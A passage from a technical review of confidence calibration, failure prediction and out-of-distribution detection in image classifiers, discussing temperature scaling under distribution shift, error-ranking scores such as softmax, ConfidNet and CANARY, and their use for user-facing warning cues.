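By 2021, more accurate networks were no longer necessarily more overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found several that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither design uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Both families remained better calibrated than the others after temperature scaling, so general overconfidence did not fully explain the difference.

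Minderer and colleagues could not explain the improvement by model size or by the amount of pretraining (initial training on a large, general dataset). Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images. For one ResNet-based model, expanding the pretraining dataset from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at about 0.018. They concluded that network architecture probably matters a great deal for calibration.

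They also questioned how much calibration matters for choosing a model. In a simulation, models could hand their least confident cases to someone else for a fixed penalty. A model with an error rate eight percentage points lower had a lower total penalty than one with an ECE 0.009 lower, as long as the models handed over no more than 70% of cases. The comparison used familiar images and weighed a large advantage in accuracy against a tiny one in calibration, so it is weak evidence about a system whose confidence is wrong by 0.2.

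In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older image models with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and found that the newer models were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. For an underconfident model, the temperature T is below 1, so recalibration raises the confidence scores.

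Without recalibration, such a model would give false cues more often than it would miss necessary ones. Hekler and colleagues suggest that excess caution may be preferable in medicine, although false cues also have drawbacks.

The study did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but possible causes include the architecture, the large and varied pretraining data, and training methods that distort images or soften the target labels. Graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, are also frequently underconfident on familiar data, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026). Whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

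### Why recalibration fails on unfamiliar data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Guo and colleagues assumed no shift, since their training, held-out and test data all came from the same source. The temperature reflects how confidence and accuracy were related on the held-out data. If accuracy falls in new conditions and confidence does not fall by the same amount, the old temperature produces the wrong scores, and the procedure does not update it.

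As *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts, Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, even when a model keeps part of its accuracy. Later studies have examined which shifts harm calibration most and whether newer models have the same problem.

Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, to ImageNet images at five severity levels. They fitted the recalibration methods on clean images only. Without recalibration, the older models became more overconfident as the corruption increased. The newer models became less accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which at first brings the two closer together in an underconfident model.

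Recalibrating an underconfident model on clean images can make it overconfident on corrupted ones. Suppose a model is right on 88% of clean images with an average confidence of 0.80, and recalibration raises its confidence to 0.88. In fog, its accuracy drops to 70%. Without recalibration, its confidence would have dropped to 0.72, which is close to correct. If its recalibrated confidence drops only to 0.81, the model is overconfident by 11 points. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in EVA. Temperature scaling increased its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, compared with no recalibration, and more elaborate methods also increased it.

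The effect of recalibration varied with the model and the shift. On a newly collected set of ordinary test images, it helped ConvNeXt but harmed EVA. On natural photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them, it harmed both models. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer, which were initially either overconfident or less underconfident than ConvNeXt and EVA, benefited on both sets.

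The newer models also did not stay robust in every field. After further training on images of skin lesions, all the models that Hekler and colleagues tested followed the older pattern, in which corruption raised both error and ECE. Hekler and colleagues infer that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data, which medical fields often lack.

### New subtypes of familiar things

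Fog and blur at least change how an image looks. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift that leaves image quality intact. In their largest test, networks learned to sort photographs into 25 broad categories, such as dogs, fish and footwear, from examples of 383 subtypes. The researchers then showed them 3,872 subtypes that had been absent from training but belonged to the same categories. These are the results for a 50-layer ResNet:

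| | Subtypes seen in training | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| ECE before recalibration | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.014 | 0.178 |

On new subtypes, accuracy fell by 30 points but confidence fell by only 11. Temperature scaling fitted on the seen subtypes made confidence scores almost perfectly calibrated on those subtypes, but left most of the calibration error on the new ones. The increase in expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed when Su and colleagues used bins of equal size, so it was not an artifact of the measure.

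To test whether any loss of accuracy would have the same effect, they corrupted images of the seen subtypes until accuracy fell by the same amount. On average, corruption lowered this network's confidence by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 for new subtypes. A new subtype in a clear photograph is close to the worst case for a warning system, because the AI is much less reliable and neither the image nor the confidence score gives the user much reason to suspect it.

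Accuracy and calibration on new subtypes suffered most in categories with few training subtypes. The network was trained on three kinds of big cat and classified 96% of new photographs of those kinds correctly. On other big cats it was right 5.3% of the time, with an ECE of 0.806. For dogs, with 117 subtypes in training, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96%, and the ECE was 0.022. A controlled experiment supports the idea that variety itself helps. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category constant, the gap in ECE between new and seen subtypes narrowed from 0.31 to 0.23.

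No single temperature suited both new and seen subtypes. The best temperature for new subtypes, fitted on those subtypes themselves, was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for seen ones. It lowered the ECE on new subtypes to between 0.02 and 0.05 but raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 0.10. Choosing the right temperature for each image would require knowing which images show a new subtype. Confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably on new subtypes, and no temperature could fix this.

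These networks had no pretraining, which makes them a hard test. A network pretrained on a broad set of ImageNet classes had a smaller gap, 0.128 instead of 0.192. The Vision Transformer belongs to a family that did well in Minderer and colleagues' comparison, but when Su and colleagues trained it from scratch, it had the highest ECE on new subtypes of the five architectures on all three ImageNet-based tests. Its architecture alone evidently does not prevent poor calibration on new subtypes.

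### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining does not always provide protection either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks that turn images into numerical features, most of them pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. They trained a simple classifier on top of each unchanged network, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

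Average accuracy across four classification tasks was 84% on clean images, 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Confidence fell far less. The networks pretrained on satellite images had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034 on clean data and 0.400 under moderate cloud. Temperature scaling, fitted once on 400 clean images per task, left the ECE under moderate cloud almost unchanged at 0.403. The networks pretrained on ordinary photographs were better calibrated under cloud, with an ECE of 0.241, but temperature scaling did not help them either.

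The satellite study's results also differ from those of Minderer and colleagues, who found that the models with the best calibration on familiar images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. That would let a buyer choose a model from ordinary test results. In the satellite study, the networks' ECE ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The networks had very similar scores on clean data, so small differences could easily change their order, and with only 16 networks the correlation is imprecise. However, the correlation also declined with noise and blur, so a good result on clean data is weak evidence about calibration in bad conditions.

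### Methods that help in part

The broadest comparison of remedies is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, for which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. They used shifts that occur in practice, including new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places, instead of artificial corruption.

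Classifiers that started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, also improved calibration on both. On shifted images, recalibrating each network before averaging worked better than recalibrating the average. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

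For single networks, the most effective step was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data. Roschewitz and colleagues added about a tenth as many textures as there were images in the original set. Temperature scaling fitted on the mixture improved calibration under shift in all eight tasks, even in medical imaging, and did at least as well as a method designed for this purpose. The network cannot classify a texture correctly, so these images probably push the temperature up. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. In ensembles, the added textures often harmed calibration under shift as well.

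Other remedies change the training. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1, so that infinitely large logits no longer minimize the loss. Entropy regularization penalizes probabilities that concentrate on one class. Before recalibration, networks trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained networks. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better.

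Ensembles helped less in the satellite study. They reduced the ECE somewhat under moderate cloud, but most of it remained. For one network, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. The two studies may differ because they built their ensembles differently. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks, whereas Lehmann and colleagues combined five simple classifiers that all received the same features. If cloud had removed the useful information from those features, all five would tend to make the same mistakes.

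Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which averages over many possible functions that fit the training data instead of using only one. Like the added textures, it made the scores more cautious in all conditions. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

### A cue threshold set before deployment

The designers of a warning system might recalibrate its classifier, check that the expected calibration error (ECE) is low, and show a cue whenever the classifier's confidence score is below the user's own chance of success. This threshold depends on the same held-out data as the recalibration, so it fails when the recalibration does.

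Suppose that in a two-class task the user has an 80% chance of success and the best temperature on familiar data is 1.5. The temperature divides the logit, the logarithm of the odds, so a recalibrated score of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) corresponds to original odds of 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or an original score of 0.89. The software therefore shows a cue whenever the original score is below 0.89.

If the correct temperature for unfamiliar inputs is 3, the top of the range Su and colleagues found for new subtypes, the AI's chance of success on those inputs is 80% only when the original odds are 4^3 = 64 to 1, a score of 0.985. Every unfamiliar input with an original score between 0.89 and 0.985 would then produce a missed cue. The designers could raise the threshold to 0.985 for all inputs, but on familiar data, odds of 64 to 1 correspond to a real chance of 94%, so users would get false cues for all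 familiar tasks on which the AI's chance is between 80% and 94%.

The better threshold depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how much harm missed and false cues do, and designers can't learn either from a test on familiar data. If the model is underconfident, they face the same choice before they set a threshold, when they decide whether to recalibrate its scores. The original scores produce false cues in normal conditions but may be nearly right in fog. Recalibration corrects the scores for normal conditions but can make them overconfident in fog.

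Designers can reduce the problem by collecting examples from the conditions in which people will use the system, labeling them correctly, and refitting the temperature. This works for shifts they anticipate or have already met. Randomly distorting the held-out images, a method that Roschewitz and colleagues describe, similarly helps only to the extent that the distortions resemble what happens in use. A separate threshold for unfamiliar inputs would avoid the compromise, but the software would first have to detect those inputs.

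Adjusting the confidence threshold to the conditions may not be enough either. Lehmann and colleagues tested a rule that sets aside the least confident 10% of predictions, whatever their scores, as a system might do to refer them to a person. As the images became more corrupted, the gain in accuracy on the remaining 90% shrank to about zero, and became slightly negative for a few networks. By then, wrong answers no longer reliably scored lower than right ones, so moving the threshold could not separate them.

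## Telling wrong predictions from right ones

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right outputs above wrong ones. A model can have either discrimination or confidence calibration without the other.

A model that is right 90% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.90 on every case is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Another model is also right 90% of the time, but reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.97 whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated (its ECE is about 0.11) because answers with a score of 0.97 are never right. Yet a threshold of 0.98 flags every error and no correct answers.

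Cues appear on the right cases only if the score discriminates between right and wrong answers. The score must also be calibrated if the software compares it with the user's own chance of success. If the user succeeds 80% of the time, this comparison produces no cues with either model, because every score is above 0.80. When the score is always 0.90, showing no cues is the best available policy, because nothing identifies the cases on which the user would do better. When the scores are 0.99 and 0.97, the software misses all 100 errors in 1,000 tasks even though the score separates them from the right answers. Recalibrating on held-out data would fix this, because the data would show that 0.97 means a wrong answer, but it would not make the constant score informative.

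### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model that gives every output the same score, and 1 for a model that gives every right output 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97.

Selective classification puts such a ranking to use. The system accepts a prediction if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, usually by passing the case to a person. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, uncertain images go to a radiologist. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve shows how the risk changes as the threshold falls and coverage grows. Here is the calculation for five predictions,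 accepted in order of their scores:

| Score | Right? | Coverage after accepting it | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | No | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | No | 100% | 40% |

Three right and two wrong predictions make six pairs of one right and one wrong. The right prediction has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The average of the last column, about 0.197, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and lower the AURC to 0.13. The difference of 0.067, called the excess AURC, comes from the ranking alone.

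The threshold for accepting a prediction should depend on the loss from abstaining. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Chow's rule, which accepts a prediction if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c, where c is the loss from abstaining and the loss from an error is 1. If the user does the task when the system abstains, c is the user's chance of getting it wrong, 1 − P_man, and the threshold becomes P_man. Okamura and Yamada's rule for over-trust is therefore Chow's rule with the user as the fallback.

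A high AUROC can still mean many missed errors at the threshold in use. Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network was right 94.3% of the time, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. A threshold that accepted 95% of the right predictions also accepted 43% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 images, that threshold would flag about 32 of the 57 errors, along with 47 right predictions. On CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 0.85, the same kind of threshold accepted 66% of the errors.

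### Why temperature scaling cannot add discrimination

Temperature scaling keeps an image's logits in the same order, so the predicted class does not change. With two classes, the ranking of images by confidence stays the same too. If Δ is the larger logit minus the smaller one and T is the temperature, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), which increases with Δ at every temperature.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can reverse the order of two images ranked by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three classes. At T = 1, an image with logits −2, −3 and −3 has a confidence of 0.576, and an image with logits 0, −0.1 and −3 has a confidence of 0.512. At T = 3, the first has 0.411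 and the second has 0.428. But such reversals happen only for unusual combinations of logits, and they don't necessarily move errors down the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues measured how temperature scaling changed AUROC on six combinations of network and image dataset. Even when they chose the temperature using the test images, AUROC rose by less than 0.003. When they fitted it on held-out images, as an engineer would have to, AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.002 to 0.018. A cue that misses errors because they score as high as right answers will therefore still miss them after recalibration.

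### Common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the network assigns to the class it predicts. It tends to be low for images that lie between two classes, where many errors occur. It requires no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel established it as the standard baseline in 2017.

The weakness of using the predicted class's probability as a confidence score is that it is the largest even when the prediction is wrong. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed using the probability of the true class instead. If this is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, since no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong, since the top class always has at least 1/K. Between these limits the prediction may be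 right or wrong, but the researchers found little overlap between the two in practice.

Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier gives that class. ConfidNet passes the classifier's features through five further layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the classifier unchanged and minimizes the squared difference between this number and the probability that the classifier gave the true class.

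ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on all six tasks, but usually by a small margin, such as 0.921 against 0.915 on CIFAR-10 and 0.863 against 0.857 on CIFAR-100. One obstacle is that an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on its training data, which leaves ConfidNet few errors to learn from. Setting aside a tenth of the data for ConfidNet helped slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of training images but only 66% of held-out ones. Doing the same on handwritten digits, where held-out errors were also rare, made error detection much worse.

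Ensembles can help here too. When their networks predict different classes for an image, the highest average probability drops, even if each network was confident, and this can move an error down the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot compared scores for three types of network on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the excess AURC almost unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. Monte Carlo dropout is a similar method that takes less compute. It runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results.

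### The softmax score against its rivals

For years, researchers tested new scores mainly against others from their own subfield. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared scores from four of these subfields on six image collections, using both familiar test images and several kinds of distribution shift. No published alternative beat the softmax score across this range. The softmax score, alone or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on everything except images of entirely new classes.

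This result describes overall reliability, and individual tasks differ. On tissue slides from familiar hospitals, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.005, half that of the plain softmax score. On photographs from wildlife cameras, its AURC was 0.143, compared with 0.062 for softmax. A designer who has labeled examples from the intended task can test both, but without them the softmax score is the safer choice.

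The comparison also showed that AUROC can be misleading when classifiers differ in accuracy. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout version of softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its creators had reported. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, leaving fewer errors to detect, and the dropout version had a lower (better) AURC on both datasets. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC, which reflects both accuracy and ranking. AUROC or excess AURC is enough to compare scores for one fixed classifier.

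Some of the softmax score's poor results came from rounding. At the usual 32-bit precision, 82% of a Vision Transformer's scores on CIFAR-10 were rounded to exactly 1, so they were tied. Switching the software to 64-bit numbers, a small change, raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949, which is a larger gain than ConfidNet made over softmax on the same images.

### Calibration methods that worsen failure prediction

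Zhu and colleagues tested training methods that reduce overconfidence and found that they often make errors harder to detect. Label smoothing, which improved calibration under shift in Roschewitz and colleagues' study, harmed error detection most on CIFAR-10, lowering the 110-layer ResNet's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, lowered it to 0.862.

These methods discourage high confidence on every training example, including easy ones. This lowers the confidence of right predictions, so their scores end up similar to those of wrong predictions. Average confidence then matches accuracy better, but the scores contain less information about which images were difficult.

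The harm was not universal. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.057, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.846. This is still a reason not to choose a model by its ECE, since calibration improved greatly without any improvement in error detection. Zhu and colleagues got better results on both calibration and error detection by training networks toward "flat minima", settings at which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

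### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have mostly confirmed that the softmax score is hard to beat. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet classifiers under 77 kinds and degrees of shift. On three representative networks, no other score's average AUROC exceeded the softmax score's by more than 0.0002.

The paper's own method, CANARY, adds information that softmax leaves out. A network's last layers turn hundreds of features into one confidence score, which means many changes in the features barely affect it. CANARY removes the main directions in which the features vary, then measures how far what remains is from the same remainder in correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It lowers the score of images that are unusual for their predicted class. Combining CANARY with softmax matched or improved the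 excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests. The gains in average AUROC were small, from 0.001 on the Vision Transformer to 0.009 on a network whose softmax score was weaker.

Other ways of measuring distance can make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a feature-distance score to softmax had this effect for a classifier with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%. Shin and Kim's analysis suggests this happens because ordinary feature distance mostly measures how well an image fits one class rather than another, which the softmax score already reflects.

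In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether a prediction is more trustworthy if it survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On clean images, this consistency ranked errors worse than softmax confidence in every model family and took 8 to 15 times as much computing. Whether a small change alters the prediction depends mainly on the gap between the two largest logits, which is already known from the original image. Consistency helped when noise or a deliberate attack had distorted the confidence score, but the benefit under noise did not carry over to new kinds of shift.

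Learned scores have done better in some newer settings. *ViLU* (2025) examines models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions. Across 13 image collections, scores trained on data detected errors better than the models' softmax-based confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studies a network that reconstructs a scene's geometry from photographs. The network failed in 64% of its least confident quarter of cases and 6% of its most confident quarter, but within each quarter its confidence score was little better than chance at telling failures from successes. A probe, a small model trained on the network's internal features, could still tell them apart, so those features evidently held information about failures that the confidence score lacked.

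*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, accepting a prediction only if one indicates that the input is familiar and the other that the answer is probably right. This worked better than a single score with one threshold, but the improvement was small when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data.

### Where confident failures come from

All these scores have trouble with an image that the network represents as a typical member of the wrong class. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect these errors. Such errors also occur on familiar kinds of data.

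One cause of confident errors is a feature that happened to go with the right answer in training. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs after removing all black cats from the training photographs. It then confidently classified some pale dogs, and some dogs on pale backgrounds, as cats. An analysis of which parts of the images mattered pointed to the light-colored areas. Because this feature had been reliable in training, it produced both the error and the high confidence.

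Wrong labels in the training data can teach a network to give wrong answers with confidence. In the test data, they make some right answers count as confident failures, so the measured number of such failures may be too high. People also disagree about the labels of some ambiguous images, and Rabanser and Papernot found that selective classification worked less well on images with more disagreement. If the correct label is partly a matter of chance, no score can fully predict whether the classifier will match it.

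The training data may also contain too few examples of something the network is supposed to recognize. Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the data used to train a classifier's final layer. The classifier then recognized only 9% of birds and cats, but its answer stayed the same under an average of 82% of small changes to these images. The answers were mostly wrong but still stable, so a consistency check would have passed many of them. Adjusting the classifier's probabilities to account for each class's true frequency removed most of the mismatch between stability and accuracy. Designers can make this adjustment only if they know or can estimate how common each class is where the system is used.

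### Searching for confident failures

Because a confidence threshold lets these errors through, researchers have developed ways to find them before a system goes into use. Bennette and colleagues trace the idea to "Beat the Machine" (2015), in which Attenberg and colleagues paid people for each confident error they found. Lakkaraju and colleagues later automated part of the search. Their algorithm groups similar images, a person labels a few, and the algorithm draws more from the groups where errors turn up. Bansal and Weld changed the search's goal to favor finding errors spread widely over the data, so that it would not keep sampling one bad group.

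Bennette and colleagues object that these searches count any error above a confidence of about 0.65 as a discovery. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 30% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. They instead divide the number of errors found by the number to expect from the confidence scores:

Standardized discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence)

If a person checks 50 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.90, the expected number of errors is five. If they find five, the ratio of errors found to errors expected is 1, which reveals no special weakness. If they find 15, the ratio is 3.

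Their own search measures how much it has to alter an image to change the classifier's answer, compared with the usual amount for predictions of similar confidence. A person then labels the images that needed unusually little alteration. The researchers ran the search 1,000 times on each of three collections, after temperature scaling. On the cat and dog images, the search found errors at four times the expected rate in the first 20 images and more than twice the expected rate over 50. The earlier methods found errors there at about the expected rate. On a collection of faces, even random sampling found nearly twice the expected number of errors, because the classifier was generally overconfident.

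This seems to conflict with Kalita and Singh's finding that how a classifier responds to small changes in an image adds almost nothing to its confidence score. But Kalita and Singh used mild changes such as blur, whereas Bennette and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would alter the answer. They also deliberately created conditions for confident errors by biasing the training data, removing color from the test images or training for too long. Their results show that the search can find such weaknesses when they exist, but not how common they are in ordinary classifiers.

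This kind of search also needs a person to supply the right answers, so designers cannot use it to decide whether to show a cue on a new case. But it can reveal a group of errors, such as pale dogs classified as cats. Designers can then collect more training images for that group or add a warning that does not depend on the confidence score.

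## Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a trigger for warnings

A classifier can give a high confidence score to an image unlike anything in its training data. Some designs therefore also check whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs in source or kind from the training data, and show a cue if it is.

In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels still apply, as when a car trained in clear weather drives into fog. The network may still classify such inputs correctly. Tesla designed its degradation detection for this kind of change. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the network has no label for, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, so any label it assigns is wrong.

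When an input's appearance changes, the line between familiar and unfamiliar is partly arbitrary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. After the first step, the images already differed from the training data, but the network still classified four out of five correctly. The researchers see no objective point at which such images become out-of-distribution.

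### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the output is wrong are different questions. The examples below, most of them from Guérin and colleagues, concern a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a cue that appears whenever the input is unfamiliar:

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, classified as a cat (correct silence) | An ordinary photograph of a frog, classified as a ship (missed cue) |
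| Unfamiliar input | A heavily brightened photograph of a cat, still classified as a cat (false cue) | A picture of a dinosaur, for which the classifier has no class (correct cue) |

The table simplifies by treating every wrong output as one that called for a cue, whatever the user's own chance of success.

Guérin and colleagues tested how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch. They knew where each test image came from, so they simulated the detector by marking the unfamiliar ones. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. With images of new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of the tests. With altered images, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct predictions. They warn that very good OOD detection results can give "a false impression of safety".

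The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar images and wrong on all images of new classes, and the test has 10,000 of each. A perfect detector then catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are of new classes when people use the system, it catches 100 of 694 errors, or 14%. The other 594 errors are on familiar images, which the detector does not flag.

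Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging monitors by the errors they discard, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. This can change which monitor looks best. When they compared six real detectors, the ranking by errors caught differed from the ranking by unfamiliar images caught. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), other recent studies also find that methods optimized for OOD detection are generally weaker at detecting failures. By contrast, the softmax score in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison did well on everything except entirely new classes.

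### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

Most detectors belong to one of three families. The first uses the classifier's uncertainty over its labels. Scores for this uncertainty include the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit and the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. This approach relies on the classifier being more uncertain when none of its labels fits the input.

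The second family measures distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis score compares the network's features for an input with those of the training images:

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average of these lists over the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. The minimum picks the nearest class, and a score far below zero marks the input as unfamiliar. Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

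Detectors in the third family fit a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of the training inputs and needs no labels. They flag inputs that the model assigns a low likelihood.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that none of these families measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes from each other, and its training doesn't reward learning what separates them from everything else.

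They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. (In OOD detection, AUROC compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones instead of right outputs with wrong ones.)

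To find out how much of the problem comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given the features of familiar and unfamiliar images and told which were which. A real detector never has that information. For four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar images from the harder unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find a curved boundary that a linear one misses, but the oracle has a large advantage over any detector in use.

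Detection also suffers because most features are irrelevant to a given kind of unfamiliar input and add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input the system will receive.

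Uncertainty over labels is an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input, because it can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network is rightly uncertain which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as certain about striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

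Some of these failures would matter little for a warning system. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, its uncertainty scores did not flag about 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may have been right on many of these examples, and warnings on those would have been false alarms.

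### Larger models, ensembles and training on outliers

Larger networks trained on more data learn more varied features, and their OOD detection improves, but slowly. For the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on the hardest set was still above 5%, and the best practical detector did considerably worse.

An ensemble flags an input as unfamiliar when its networks disagree about it. The networks disagree more when the training data leave more doubt about which one is correct. With more data, the networks that fit the data become more alike, and in principle they could all agree on an input from a class none of them has seen. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a related method that averages over many possible settings of a network's last layer. As they added training images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, the method got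 worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network. The argument applies less to very large networks, because many different settings can fit the same data equally well and still disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to assign them equal probability across all classes. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection of most sets of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers used in training. Training the network to be unsure about unusual images also lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, for example through fog or blur.

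Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely

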